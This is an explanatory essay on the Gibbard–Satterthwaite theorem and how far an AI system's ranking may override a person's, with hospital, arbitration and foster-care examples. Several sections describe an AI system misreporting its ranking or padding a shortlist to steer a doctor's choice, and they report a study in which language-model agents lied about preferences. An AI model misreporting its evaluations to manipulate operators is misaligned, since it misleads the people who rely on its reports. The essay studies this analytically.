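# Does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limit how far an AI system may override a person's own ranking?

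## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and what it assumes

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of rules for turning several people's rankings of the same options into one decision. Roughly, the theorem is that almost every such rule sometimes rewards someone for submitting a false ranking. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in the 1970s, with elections in mind. It also applies to any two parties who rank the same options, even if one is software.

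Suppose a doctor must choose among three treatments and ranks them A > B > C. A program ranks them B > A > C by predicted recovery. The hospital needs a rule that takes both rankings and returns one treatment. The doctor is the *operator*, the person whose ranking the rule may set aside. The program is the *system*, its ranking is the *evaluation*, and an *override* is a decision that gives the operator something other than their first choice because of the evaluation. The hospital could always follow the doctor or always follow the program, but most people would want something in between, and would then have to decide how much weight to give the evaluation.

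The obvious rule is the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a third, then picks the option with the highest total. With the two lists above, A and B tie with three points each, so the hospital also needs a way to break ties.

| Doctor reports | Program reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | B > A > C | 3 | 3 | 0 | tie of A and B |
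| A > C > B | B > A > C | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| A > B > C | B > C > A | 2 | 3 | 1 | B |

If ties go to the program's favourite, the patient gets B. The doctor can prevent that by falsely ranking B last, as in the second row, so that A wins outright. If ties go to the doctor's favourite, whoever controls the program can falsely rank A last, as in the third row. Whichever way the hospital breaks the tie, the losing side can gain by lying. The best-known reply to this objection, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!", is usually credited to the eighteenth-century Jean-Charles de Borda, after whom the count is named, and Shah quotes it in lecture slides for a computer science course.

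"Lie" is a strong word for what the doctor does here, since the doctor may sincerely believe that A is better for the patient. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, uses "manipulation" as a technical term for misreporting one's preferences for strategic reasons, and the theorem doesn't assume a bad motive.

### The statement

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Let f(P1, P2) be the option the rule picks when voter 1 submits the ranking P1 and voter 2 submits P2. The rule is strategy-proof for voter 1 if, for every true ranking P1, every other report P1′ and every P2, f(P1, P2) is at least as high on P1 as f(P1′, P2). The same must hold for voter 2. This standard is demanding because a rule fails it if a voter can gain by lying under even one combination of rankings, even if that combination is rare and the liar would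 have to know the other ballot to spot the chance.

A rule is *dictatorial* if it always selects one fixed party's favourite among the possible outcomes. It satisfies *unanimity* if it selects an outcome whenever everyone ranks that outcome first. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. With two parties and no ties in their rankings, this means there is no other outcome that both prefer.

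The theorem can then be put as follows:

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that accept any ranking from each party and pick exactly one option without using chance. If at least three options can win and such a rule is strategy-proof, then it is dictatorial.

This is close to the wording in Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), which restates his earlier result. He first proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). Satterthwaite reached the theorem by a quite different route in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, a 1974 discussion paper that became a journal article in 1975. Textbook versions differ slightly. Vartiainen's *Microeconomics I* (2013) requires that every option on the list can win, and it states the result as an equivalence because a dictatorship is trivially strategy-proof. The dictator gets their favourite by telling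 the truth, and nobody else's report matters. Other versions require unanimity. These differences matter little, for a reason that comes up in the proof.

In the hospital's case, if all the conditions hold, a strategy-proof rule must either let the evaluation fully determine the outcome or give it no influence. The rule can't give the evaluation a third of the say.

### The conditions

The condition about three outcomes applies to the outcomes the rule can produce, not to every option listed. If the hospital's list has ten treatments but the rule can only ever produce three of them, the theorem applies to those three. A rule that always prescribes the same treatment is also strategy-proof, because no report changes the outcome.

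"Any ranking" means that no ranking by either party is ruled out in advance. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so the rule must produce an outcome for all 36 pairs of rankings, one from each party. The proof applies the rule to awkward pairs, so some of its steps may fail if some rankings never occur.

The conditions "without using chance" and "exactly one option" are linked, because a tie must still be broken before there is a single outcome. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule that allows ties is open to manipulation without knowing how ties will be broken, and if a coin toss breaks them, the real outcomes are lotteries.

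The remaining condition is that every ranking entering the rule comes from a party who has preferences about the outcome and can report a different ranking. It is easy to overlook because it is obviously met in an election. A doctor plainly meets it too, while a program may or may not, but for now the program will count as a full voter.

An AI system usually produces scores, such as a 71 per cent chance of recovery, but the extra information in scores does not avoid the theorem's limits. Gibbard's 1973 paper derives the voting result from a broader theorem about any procedure in which parties choose actions and the actions fix an outcome. Apart from trivial cases, no such procedure can guarantee each party a best action that is independent of what the others do. Adding several rounds of proposals and replies does not avoid the limits either. Vartiainen gives the short argument, which economists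 call the revelation principle. If each party had a best way to play the more elaborate procedure regardless of the others, the hospital could collect the rankings, play those best strategies on everyone's behalf and announce the result. That would be a strategy-proof voting rule, which the theorem already covers. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) gives an analogous result for rules that produce a whole ranking instead of one winner.

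### A proof with two voters

The quickest proof uses menus. With voter 1's report fixed, voter 2's *menu* is the set of outcomes that voter 2 can reach by changing their own report. Voter 2's report selects from the menu but doesn't affect what is on it. So under a strategy-proof rule voter 2 must always receive their favourite item on the menu, because otherwise they could get it by submitting a different report. Conversely, if each voter always gets their favourite from their menu, nobody has a reason to lie. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, trace this equivalence to work by Peter Hammond in 1979. Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*, built a proof of the theorem on it, and the argument below is a small version of theirs.

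With three options and a rule that is strategy-proof and always produces a Pareto efficient outcome, voter 1's favourite must be on voter 2's menu. If both voters put A first, A is the only efficient outcome, so voter 2 can reach A.

Now suppose voter 1 reports A > B > C. The menu contains A, so there are four possible menus: A alone, A and C, A and B, or all three. We have to rule out the menus with two items.

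Suppose the menu is A and C, and voter 2 reports B > C > A. The outcome is then C, which voter 2 prefers to A. But both voters prefer B to C, so the outcome is inefficient.

Suppose the menu is A and B. Efficiency alone does not rule this out, so we compare it with the menu that voter 1 would create by reporting A > C > B. By the argument just given, with B and C exchanged, this second menu cannot be A and B, so it either is A alone or contains C.

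- If it is A alone, let voter 2 report C > B > A. A voter 1 whose true ranking is A > B > C gets B by telling the truth and A by reporting A > C > B. The lie pays.
- If it contains C, let voter 2 report C > A > B. A voter 1 whose true ranking is A > C > B gets C by telling the truth. By reporting A > B > C, the same voter would leave voter 2 to choose between A and B, and voter 2 would take A. The lie pays again.

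So the menu contains either voter 1's favourite alone or all three options. The argument doesn't depend on how the options are labelled, so it applies to each of voter 1's six possible reports.

We still have to show that all six reports lead to the same kind of menu. Suppose two reports both put A first, but one leads to a menu with A alone and the other to the full menu. If voter 2 puts B first, a voter 1 whose true ranking leads to the full menu gets B, but could have had A by sending the other report. So reports with the same favourite must lead to the same kind of menu. Now suppose that reports with A on top lead to A alone, while reports with B on top lead to the full menu. Let voter 1's true ranking be B > A > C and let voter 2 put C first. Voter 1 gets C by reporting truthfully and A by putting A first, so lying is again profitable. The menu must therefore be of the same kind for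 every report. If it is always voter 1's favourite alone, voter 1 is a dictator. If it is always all three options, voter 2 always gets their favourite and is the dictator.

The proof assumed efficiency, which the theorem does not mention. Demuynck (2026) shows in the university lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* that unanimity and strategy-proofness imply it. Suppose the rule were inefficient and picked B although both voters prefer A. Now suppose A moves to the top of each voter's list, one list at a time, without reordering the rest. The same options remain above and below B. If the outcome changed to something the voter ranks above B, that voter would have gained by misreporting the old ranking. If it changed to something below B, the voter would gain by misreporting the new one. Strategy-proofness rules out both, so B still wins even when A tops both lists, which contradicts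 unanimity. A similar argument derives unanimity from the weaker assumption that every option can win, which is why the textbook versions of the theorem agree.

For more than two voters, Demuynck uses induction. If voters 1 and 2 must submit identical ballots, the rule becomes one with one fewer voter, which has a dictator by the previous step. If that dictator is one of the other voters, that voter also dictates the original rule. If it is the merged pair, Demuynck holds the other ballots fixed and applies the two-voter result to show that either voter 1 or voter 2 is the dictator. The dictator cannot change from voter 1 to voter 2 when a third voter changes their ballot, because that third voter could then choose between two dictators and would sometimes lie to get the one they preferred.

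### Ways out

The theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes. With two, a decision rule can avoid dictatorship without giving anyone a reason to misreport their preference. Suppose the hospital only has to decide whether to operate, and it operates when the doctor and the program both recommend it. Neither gains by recommending the option they don't prefer, and neither is a dictator, since each can block surgery but can't force it. With more voters, a simple majority vote has the same properties. Many real overrides have this form, with a person proposing something and a system accepting or rejecting it. But splitting a three-way choice into a series of two-way votes doesn't avoid the theorem. If the hospital first sets A against B and then the winner against C, the procedure still has three possible outcomes, and a voter may want to back a weak option in the first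 round.

The theorem's conclusion can be avoided when the options lie on a line, such as doses of a drug, and preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that each party has one ideal dose and, of two doses on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. With three voters, the rule that picks the median of their ideal doses is strategy-proof. A voter whose ideal is below the median can move it only by claiming an ideal above it, which pushes the median further from the voter's real ideal. For two voters, Barberà's *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* adds a fixed dose chosen in advance and takes the median of the three numbers. If the fixed dose is 40 mg, the doctor's ideal is 20 and the program's is 50, the patient gets 40, and neither the doctor nor the program can bring the result closer to its own ideal by exaggerating.

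Barberà also describes a version that can give one party more power, which bears directly on how far an override can go. Suppose the rule sets a band of doses, say from 30 to 50 mg. If the doctor's ideal is inside the band, the patient gets that dose, whatever the program recommends. If the doctor's ideal is above the band, the patient gets the median of the band's upper edge, the doctor's ideal and the program's ideal. If it is below the band, the rule uses the lower edge instead. So a doctor who wants 70 mg gets 50 if the program recommends 40, 60 if it recommends 60, and the full 70 if it recommends 90. Neither the doctor nor the program can gain by misreporting an ideal. The doctor's power grows with the width of the band, from equal standing with the program when the band is a single point to dictatorship when it covers the whole range. When the options lie on a line, the hospital can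 therefore set the weight of the program's evaluation almost continuously. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that every strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences belongs to this general family of medians.

The exception for single-peaked rankings applies only when both parties' rankings are single-peaked along the same line. Surgery, tablets and physiotherapy have no natural order. Doses do, but a program might still predict good results at both ends and poor ones in the middle, which would give its ranking two peaks.

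Still, with three options, ruling out a single ranking can be enough to escape the theorem. Suppose two parties each rank A, B and C, and the rule picks whichever of their first choices comes earlier in the alphabet. Only a party with the ranking C > A > B ever has a reason to lie. If the other party puts B first, an honest answer leads to B, while claiming A as the first choice leads to A, which this party prefers. If neither party can hold that ranking, the rule is strategy-proof and has no dictator. With more options, the theorem is less sensitive to excluded rankings, and a much smaller set than the full one can be enough to force a dictatorship.

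The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance. For example, the hospital could draw one of the two ballots at random and follow its first choice. Neither voter gains by misreporting, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter wants their true favourite at the top. The draw need not be even, so the hospital could follow the program with a probability of 30 per cent and the doctor otherwise. But Gibbard proved in 1977 that any strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a random mixture of rules in which only one voter's ballot counts and rules in which only a fixed pair of options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule never picks one that everybody ranks below the same alternative, the mixture contains only dictatorships, in which one voter's first choice always wins. With a doctor and a program as the only voters, the hospital can then choose only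 the probability of following the program.

Gibbard called such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions, and an example from Vartiainen shows part of the reason. Three voters each value their own favourite at 50, the other two voters' favourites at 10 and 0, and a fourth option at 40. Drawing a ballot at random gives each voter 20 on average, while the fourth option would give each of them 40. The draw never selects that option because nobody ranks it first. Gibbard found that only a plain dictatorship is left if one also requires that no other lottery be better for everyone in expectation.

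The last case the theorem does not cover is private assignment, where each person receives something and cares only about what they receive. For example, three nurses have to divide three shifts. Under a *serial dictatorship*, they choose in a fixed order, perhaps by seniority, each taking their favourite remaining shift. The second nurse's menu is the two shifts that the first nurse did not take. Nothing the second nurse reports can change that menu, so reporting truthfully is best. Gonczarowski and colleagues use this rule as their model of a procedure whose strategy-proofness anyone can see from its description.

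The outcomes here are whole rosters, of which there are six. A nurse who cares only about their own shift is indifferent between two rosters that give them the same one, so most rankings of the six rosters never occur and the theorem does not apply. This exception would disappear, at least in part, if nurses cared which colleagues worked alongside them. The first nurse still meets the definition of a dictator, since they always get a roster they like best, but their choice leaves the rest of the roster open, so the second nurse's report also counts.

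Other assignment rules have no dictator even in the literal sense. In Top Trading Cycles, each shift has its own priority order over the nurses. Every nurse points to their favourite remaining shift, and every shift points to its highest-priority remaining nurse. Nurses in a closed loop take the shifts they point to and leave, and the process repeats. This rule is strategy-proof and efficient for the nurses, and if each has top priority for a different shift, no nurse always gets their favourite. Payments can provide another way around the theorem. Vartiainen notes that strategy-proof rules reach the best overall choice when money can compensate the parties and each values it in the same simple, additive way, though this is of little use to a doctor and a program.

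### A vote or a fixed fact

The shifts' priorities in Top Trading Cycles are also rankings that someone had to supply. Gonczarowski and colleagues treat them as fixed in advance because, in their model, only the applicants act strategically, not the institutions that rank them. The ranking by the hospital's program can be treated the same way if the program computes it from the patient's records by a method that nobody with a stake in the result can adjust. Then only the doctor can misreport, so the two-voter proof no longer applies. For any given evaluation, the hospital can fix any menu, such as a shortlist without the program's lowest-ranked treatment, and let the doctor pick from it. The doctor has no reason to lie, and the theorem doesn't limit how much the evaluation may remove from the menu.

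Adding up ranks is still unsafe, because the doctor's lie in the opening example worked without any change to the program's ranking. The hospital can let the evaluation shape the menu as much as it wishes, provided that the doctor's own report does not affect the menu. But if the maker of treatment B can tune the program, the evaluation is a ballot and the dictatorship result applies in full. Anyone who invokes the theorem against an override therefore has to settle first whether the system's ranking is a vote or a fixed fact.

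## Choosing an arbitrator: one side shortlists, the other picks

When a union and an employer cannot settle a dispute, they often take it to an arbitrator instead of a court, and both usually have a say in who the arbitrator is. An agency sends them a list of candidates, each side ranks the list, and some procedure is used to choose one candidate based on the two rankings. Both rankings are clearly votes here, so the case shows how people behave when the theorem applies. It has also led economists to shortlisting, a procedure that would suit a person and an AI system.

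### Vetoes and ranks

Many arbitration agencies use a procedure that de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014), call veto-rank. With five names on the list, each side vetoes two and ranks the other three, without seeing the other's choices. At least one name remains, since the two sides can veto at most four. The remaining candidate with the lowest sum of ranks becomes the arbitrator, and a lottery breaks ties.

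If both sides are honest, the outcome is Pareto efficient, and neither side gets an arbitrator it ranks below its middle candidate. De Clippel and colleagues call the second property the minimal satisfaction test.

Honesty isn't always the best strategy, though. Suppose the union ranks the candidates a > b > c > d > e and the employer ranks them b > a > c > d > e. If both are honest, they both veto d and e, and a lottery decides between a and b. If the employer is honest, the union can do better by vetoing b and e, which leaves a and c, so a wins for certain. The employer can likewise secure b by vetoing a and e if the union is honest. If both try this, only c and d survive and c wins, although both sides prefer a and b to c.

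Some evidence suggests that real employers misreport. New Jersey's public employment commission used veto-rank from 1985 to 1996. Its records contain 249 instances in which an employer saw the same two arbitrators on two different lists, with neither arbitrator having been selected in between. De Clippel and colleagues found that the employer reversed the order of the two in about a third of these instances. This is only suggestive, because an employer might honestly want a different arbitrator for a different kind of case.

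Since strategy-proofness would lead to a dictatorship here, de Clippel and colleagues require only that outcomes be good in equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing its own move alone. They prove that no procedure in which both sides move at once has equilibria that are always efficient and always pass the minimal satisfaction test. So they turn to procedures in which the sides take turns.

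### Shortlisting and the rule of k names

In shortlisting, one side names three of the five candidates and the other side picks one of the three. The second mover only has to pick its favourite. The first mover should find its own favourite among the second mover's top three and list that candidate with the second mover's bottom two. If both sides play this way, the outcome is efficient and passes the test. According to de Clippel and colleagues, no other two-step procedure guarantees both.

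The idea is much older than arbitration agencies. Barberà and Coelho (2004), in *On the rule of k names*, trace it to the early sixth century, when the clergy and leading citizens in parts of Eastern Europe chose three candidates and the archbishop made one of them bishop. In their general version, a committee votes to shortlist k candidates, and one person outside the committee appoints one of them. *Balancing the power to appoint officers* gives a modern example, the "Missouri Plan", which several US states use to fill seats on their supreme courts.

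The split of power between the two sides depends on k. If k is one, the committee decides, and if k equals the number of candidates, the outsider does. Barberà and Coelho illustrate the cases in between by replacing the committee with a single proposer, who ranks four candidates a > b > c > d and faces a chooser who ranks them c > b > a > d. With k = 2, the proposer lists a and d, and the chooser takes a. With k = 3, the proposer can no longer get a, because any list of three contains b or c, and the chooser prefers both to a. The proposer's best list is then a, b and d, from which the chooser takes b.

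Candidate d never wins, but without d the outcome would be b for k = 2 and c for k = 3, both better for the chooser. Proposers therefore have a reason to keep hopeless candidates in the pool. The two sides may also have to agree on k and on who proposes before they can start. Barberà and Coelho (2022), in *Compromising on compromise rules*, design three mechanisms in which the parties settle both questions themselves.

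### The experiment

De Clippel and colleagues compared veto-rank with shortlisting in a laboratory at New York University, with 70 undergraduates using veto-rank and 88 using shortlisting. Each pair of students chose among five options that stood in for arbitrators. The options were worth $1.00, $0.75, $0.50, $0.25 and nothing, in a different order for each student, and both students could see both orders. Each session had 40 rounds, with a new partner every round and a new pair of rankings every ten rounds. The students kept what they earned, plus $10 for turning up.

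The table shows the results for each pair of rankings. "Below the middle" means at least one player got an option they ranked below third, and the payoffs are averaged across the two players.

| Rankings of the two players | Honest under veto-rank | Inefficient outcomes: veto-rank / shortlisting | Below the middle: veto-rank / shortlisting | Joint payoff: veto-rank / shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
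| abcde and edcba | 50% | 0% / 0% | 27% / 18% | always $1.00 |
| abcde and bacde | 43% | 9% / 3% | 3% / 1% | $1.67 / $1.72 |
| abcde and cbade | 31% | 12% / 11% | 12% / 11% | $1.36 / $1.39 |
| abcde and ecabd | 26% | 19% / 7% | 21% / 10% | $1.26 / $1.30 |

Between half and three quarters of the reports under veto-rank were dishonest. Some of the honest reports may also have been strategic, since honesty is sometimes the best reply. The dishonest reports don't look random, because for two of the four pairs of rankings, more than 60 per cent of them were best replies to an honest opponent.

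Shortlisting did better than veto-rank on both criteria, and the difference was statistically significant for every pair of rankings except the third. Practice didn't fix the problems with veto-rank, since bad outcomes for the last three pairs were somewhat more common among students who saw those rankings late in the session than among those who saw them early. However, the monetary advantage of shortlisting was only 2 to 3 per cent, and for the third pair it could have been due to chance.

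The third pair is also where the theory did worst. Both players rank b second and put d and e at the bottom, but they disagree about whether a or c is best. A selfish first mover lists a, d and e, expecting the other player to take a. Some second movers took d or e instead, which cost them money and cost the first mover more. All but one of the inefficient outcomes arose this way. De Clippel and colleagues read this as retaliation against a greedy list, since the first mover could have offered b as a compromise. For the second pair, where no such compromise exists, most players accepted equally one-sided lists. Many first movers seem to have anticipated the risk of retaliation, and 42 per cent of them included the compromise b.

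These first movers chose their lists freely, and nobody expected them to list the options they liked best, but an AI system could be required to list the options it rates highest.

### A system that supplies the shortlist

US federal hiring once worked similarly. Barberà and Coelho, citing a 1995 government report, say that examiners scored each applicant on tests, training and experience, and the manager had to hire one of the top three available candidates. They treat this as a rule of three names in which a neutral scoring test replaces the committee.

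Now suppose a system ranks n options and the operator picks from its top m. We assume for now that the evaluation is fixed, so nobody can adjust it to get the outcome they want.

The operator then has no reason to lie, whatever m is. The list depends only on the evaluation, so a false report can't change it and can only lead to a worse pick from it.

The outcome is also Pareto efficient for the two rankings. Suppose the operator picks x, but both the operator and the system rank some y higher. Since x is among the system's top m and the system ranks y above x, y must also be on the list. But then the operator would not have picked x.

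The shorter the system's list, the stronger its override. With ten options, a list of nine only rules out the system's last choice, while a list of one leaves the operator nothing to decide. A list of m options out of n leaves out n − m, so at worst the operator gets their choice number n − m + 1. The system never gets anything below its own choice number m. With five options and a list of three, neither side gets anything below its third choice, so an honest shortlist passes the minimal satisfaction test without either side having to guess what the other will do.

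A hospital that wants to keep its doctor honest has to use some form of shortlist. By the menu argument used to prove the theorem, a rule is strategy-proof for the operator, here the doctor, only if it always gives them their favourite from a menu that their own report can't change. With two parties, the only other input is the evaluation, so the menu depends on that alone.

If the rule must also be efficient, the menu has to be a list of the system's top choices, with none skipped. Suppose it contained x but left out some y that the system ranks above x. An operator who ranks y first and x second would then get x, although both parties prefer y.

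The length of the list can still vary with the evaluation. For example, the hospital could list every treatment whose predicted chance of recovery is within five percentage points of the best. If the predictions are 71, 69, 67 and 40 per cent, the doctor chooses among three treatments. If they are 71, 60, 55 and 40 per cent, the list contains only one. In either case, the doctor has no reason to misreport their preferences.

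"Efficient" here refers to the two rankings, so none of this shows that the override is a good idea. If the predictions are poor, the list may leave out the treatment that would have worked best.

### A system that can gain by lying

However, if the system, or whoever controls it, cares about the outcome and can adjust the evaluation, misreporting the system's ranking can help it get a better result. Suppose its true ranking is a > b > c, the operator's is b > a > c, and m = 2. The honest shortlist is a and b, and the operator picks b. If the system instead reports a > c > b, the shortlist is a and c, and the operator picks a, so the system gets its first choice instead of its second.

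The same trick works for every list length strictly between 1 and n. Suppose the operator ranks the system's second choice first and the system's first choice second. An honest list includes both, since it has at least two options, so the operator picks the system's second choice. If the system instead reports that option as its last choice, the option is left off the list, since the list has fewer than n options, and the operator picks the system's first choice.

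The system can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking unless the shortlist has only one name (m = 1) or includes every candidate (m = n). With m = 1, the system always gets its favourite by telling the truth, and with m = n, its report makes no difference. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem extends this result from shortlists to every rule it covers.

Barberà and Coelho's four-candidate example shows how much a proposer can gain by lying. The proposer is now a system with the ranking a > b > c > d, and the operator's ranking is c > b > a > d. The last two columns give the outcomes Barberà and Coelho work out for a strategic proposer, and the two before them give those of an honest top-m list.

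| m | Honest list | Operator picks | System's best list | Operator picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | a | a |
| 2 | a, b | b | a, d | a |
| 3 | a, b, c | c | a, b, d | b |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | c | a, b, c, d | c |

When m is 2 or 3, a system that lies gets the outcome that an honest system would get only from a shortlist with one fewer option. More generally, a system that knows the operator's ranking can get its favourite among the operator's top n − m + 1 options by shortlisting it alongside options that the operator likes less.

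A lying system still can't push the operator below choice number n − m + 1, because the operator's guarantee holds for any list of m options, honest or not. If the system knows the operator's ranking and lies as well as it can, the outcome is still efficient, because any option both parties preferred would also be among the operator's top n − m + 1, and the system would have chosen its list to get that option instead. So the theorem doesn't rule out tolerable results when one side has a reason to lie.

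Still, falsely ranking b last would badly mislead a doctor who reads the program's ranking to learn about the treatments. Lying also requires a good guess at the operator's ranking. If the system pads its list with d and the operator turns out to like d better than a, the system ends up with its own last choice. The experiment avoided this problem by showing both players both rankings. A system that has watched the same doctor make hundreds of decisions might know that doctor's ranking almost as well.

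Padding may also provoke a response, as it did among the students. Barberà and Coelho point out that a chooser who deals with the same proposer repeatedly can threaten to pick d whenever the list is a and d. A proposer who believes the threat does better to list a and b, which leads to b. So the operator's reason for honesty holds for a single decision but can fail when one pick influences later lists.

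### When the operator supplies the inputs

An operator may be able to influence today's list as well as tomorrow's. Programs that predict recovery need information about the patient, which the doctor often enters. The doctor's notes then affect the evaluation and, through it, the shortlist.

Suppose the program shortlists its top two treatments and the doctor picks one. On accurate notes, the program ranks the treatments A > B > C, while the doctor prefers C > B > A. The list is A and B, so the doctor picks B. But if C works best for patients in severe pain, the doctor can exaggerate the patient's pain in the notes until the program ranks C above B. The list is then A and C, and the doctor gets C without anyone tampering with the program and while choosing sincerely from the list.

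The proof that the operator has no reason to lie assumed that the operator's reports can't change the list, but here the doctor's notes can. The doctor can in effect choose any treatment that some version of the notes would put on the list. If the right entry can get any treatment listed, a doctor willing to falsify notes faces no override, however short the list. The override then constrains only honest doctors, and the hospital's records get worse. Some child-protection workers altered the inputs to an algorithm whose scores they saw, so this is a practical worry.

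Retraining can create the same problem more slowly. If the hospital retrains the program on the treatments doctors pick, each pick also influences future lists. A doctor who slightly prefers A today might pick B to keep it available for later patients.

The hospital can prevent this and still use some of the doctor's knowledge, as long as the doctor can't move the list in their own favour. Laboratory results would usually meet that condition, and so might notes by a second clinician with no view about the treatment. If the program needs the doctor's own judgement of the patient, the hospital may have to rely on audits or on the doctor's honesty.

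### Whether language models report truthfully

So far, the system has been treated as either a fixed evaluation or a party that lies whenever lying gets it a better outcome. Which description fits a language model better is partly an empirical question. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) provides some evidence, though it studies matching rather than shortlists.

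The researchers had language models play five applicants competing for five places, presented as jobs, high schools or nurseries. Each applicant received its true ranking of the places and a description of the procedure, then submitted a ranking, which could differ from the true one. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would get them a better place. The models were GPT-5.2, with its reasoning effort set to "none", and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from late 2025. Each combination of model, procedure, setting and preferences was run 100 times.

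Under a serial dictatorship with a random order, 99 to 100 per cent of the models' reports were truthful. Earlier experiments with people had found 40 to 60 per cent, although the instructions were different. The models were also mostly honest under deferred acceptance, where applicants work down their lists, each place provisionally goes to its best applicant so far, and applicants can't gain by lying. For the two sets of preferences that allow a comparison, the models reported truthfully 95 per cent of the time and people about 55 per cent.

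The Boston mechanism, once used to assign school places in that city, by contrast makes each acceptance final immediately. An applicant rejected by a popular first choice may therefore find the second choice already full. Applicants can often benefit from lying about their rankings, and the models often lied. When they did, they frequently got a place they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had been honest.

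The models sometimes lied even when lying could not help them. Top Trading Cycles is strategy-proof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, yet Gemini's reports were mostly only 70 to 90 per cent truthful there. A more efficient variant of deferred acceptance does sometimes reward lying, but the models were truthful 87 per cent of the time, against about 70 per cent for people, and many of their lies backfired. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood the more complicated procedures or reasoned too cleverly about them. The models were also less truthful when the places were described as jobs than when they were described as schools or nurseries. In some runs, the models' reasoning included a mechanism's name and its best strategy, although the prompt contained neither, so part of their honesty may come from textbook economics in their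 training data.

An operator picking from a shortlist is much like someone choosing in a serial dictatorship, so a language model in that role would probably take its favourite. A system supplying a shortlist of intermediate length is closer to an applicant under the Boston mechanism, because the right lie can improve its outcome. Stronger models would presumably be better at finding that lie. If a hospital gives a language model a goal and lets it rank the treatments, it would be safer to treat its ranking as a vote. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a model only has to predict recovery and nobody has given it a preference about the result.

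## Foster homes ranked by caseworkers and by an algorithm

Foster care is temporary care for children whom the authorities have removed from their parents because of abuse or neglect. A caseworker is responsible for finding each child a home, and each placement can affect others because a home that takes one child may have no room for the next. Highsmith (2024), in *Matching Design with Algorithms and Applications to Foster Care*, models an agency in which both the caseworker and an algorithm rank the homes for each child.

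The caseworker is the operator here, and the algorithm is the system, which ranks homes by predicted stability, the chance that a placement will last. A placement is unstable if the foster family gives the child back early because the relationship has broken down. Agencies have their own reasons to avoid this, since private agencies hold contracts that depend on their performance and local authorities face federal penalties for poor results (Highsmith, 2026, *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*).

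A caseworker may disagree with an algorithm's ranking for good or bad reasons. She might know that a child is terrified of dogs, which the database doesn't record, or she might favour a home because it is a short drive from the office. The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange recommends adoptive families to caseworkers, and a survey that Highsmith cites found only 32 per cent approval of its recommendations. The recommendations may have been poor, so the figure doesn't show who was right, but it suggests that an agency can't count on caseworkers to follow an algorithm voluntarily.

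We assume for now that nobody can adjust the evaluations, and leave aside Highsmith's separate theorem about an algorithm whose owner can misreport. Only the caseworkers can then lie, and each cares only about where their own child goes. This is private assignment, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply. If the caseworkers took turns choosing homes, as in a serial dictatorship, none of them could gain by lying. The incentive to lie comes from an extra requirement that Highsmith places on the assignment.

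### Unanimous matchings

Each caseworker ranks the homes that are acceptable for the child and can refuse the others. An acceptable home is *undominated* for a child if no other acceptable home ranks higher with both the caseworker and the algorithm. Suppose the caseworker ranks four homes 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 and the algorithm ranks them 2 > 1 > 4 > 3. Home 1 is undominated because the caseworker ranks it first, and home 2 is undominated because the algorithm ranks it first. Homes 3 and 4 are dominated because the caseworker and the algorithm both rank home 1 above them.

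One assignment is a *unanimous improvement* on another if it puts more children in undominated homes or places more children overall, without doing worse on the other measure. An assignment is a *unanimous matching* if no other assignment is a unanimous improvement on it.

This has little in common with unanimity in voting, which only requires a rule to choose an option if everyone ranks it first. An undominated home may not be anyone's first choice. For example, if the caseworker ranks three homes 1 > 2 > 3 and the algorithm ranks them 3 > 2 > 1, home 2 is undominated. A child can also miss out on a home that both sides rank first, because it may go to another child.

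With one child to place, a unanimous matching is an outcome that is Pareto efficient for the two rankings. The caseworker's favourite home always qualifies, so an agency could let the caseworker choose and have both unanimity and honesty. Unanimity is harder to satisfy with more children, because a home counts as dominated even if the better home is taken. In the four-home example, home 3 stays dominated after other children have moved into homes 1 and 2.

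Unanimity also doesn't determine how much weight the caseworker's ranking gets relative to the algorithm's. Swapping the two rankings would leave the same homes undominated, so a child can end up in the caseworker's last choice if the algorithm ranks it first. Only one home is undominated when the rankings are identical, but all of them are when the rankings are exact opposites, and unanimity then requires only that the agency place as many children as possible. The requirement therefore restricts the agency least when the caseworkers and the algorithm disagree most, which is when the agency most needs to know whom to follow.

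### How the mechanisms work

Take three children and three homes, with every home acceptable for every child.

| Child | Caseworker's ranking | Algorithm's ranking | Undominated homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 > 2 > 3 | 2 > 1 > 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Ben | 1 > 2 > 3 | 1 > 2 > 3 | 1 |
| Cal | 3 > 2 > 1 | 2 > 3 > 1 | 2 and 3 |

If the caseworkers choose in this order, Ana gets home 1, Ben gets home 2 and Cal gets home 3. Ben's home is dominated, because his caseworker and the algorithm both rank home 1 above home 2 for him.

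Highsmith's Serial Dictatorship with Indifference also takes the children in order, but it treats all of a child's undominated homes as equally good and puts off choosing among them. It first reserves "home 1 or home 2" for Ana. Ben's only undominated home is home 1, so he gets it and Ana takes home 2. Cal can then have home 3. All three children get undominated homes, but Ana does not get her caseworker's first choice, as she would have under an ordinary serial dictatorship. If a child cannot be given an undominated home without breaking an earlier commitment, the child gets another acceptable home.

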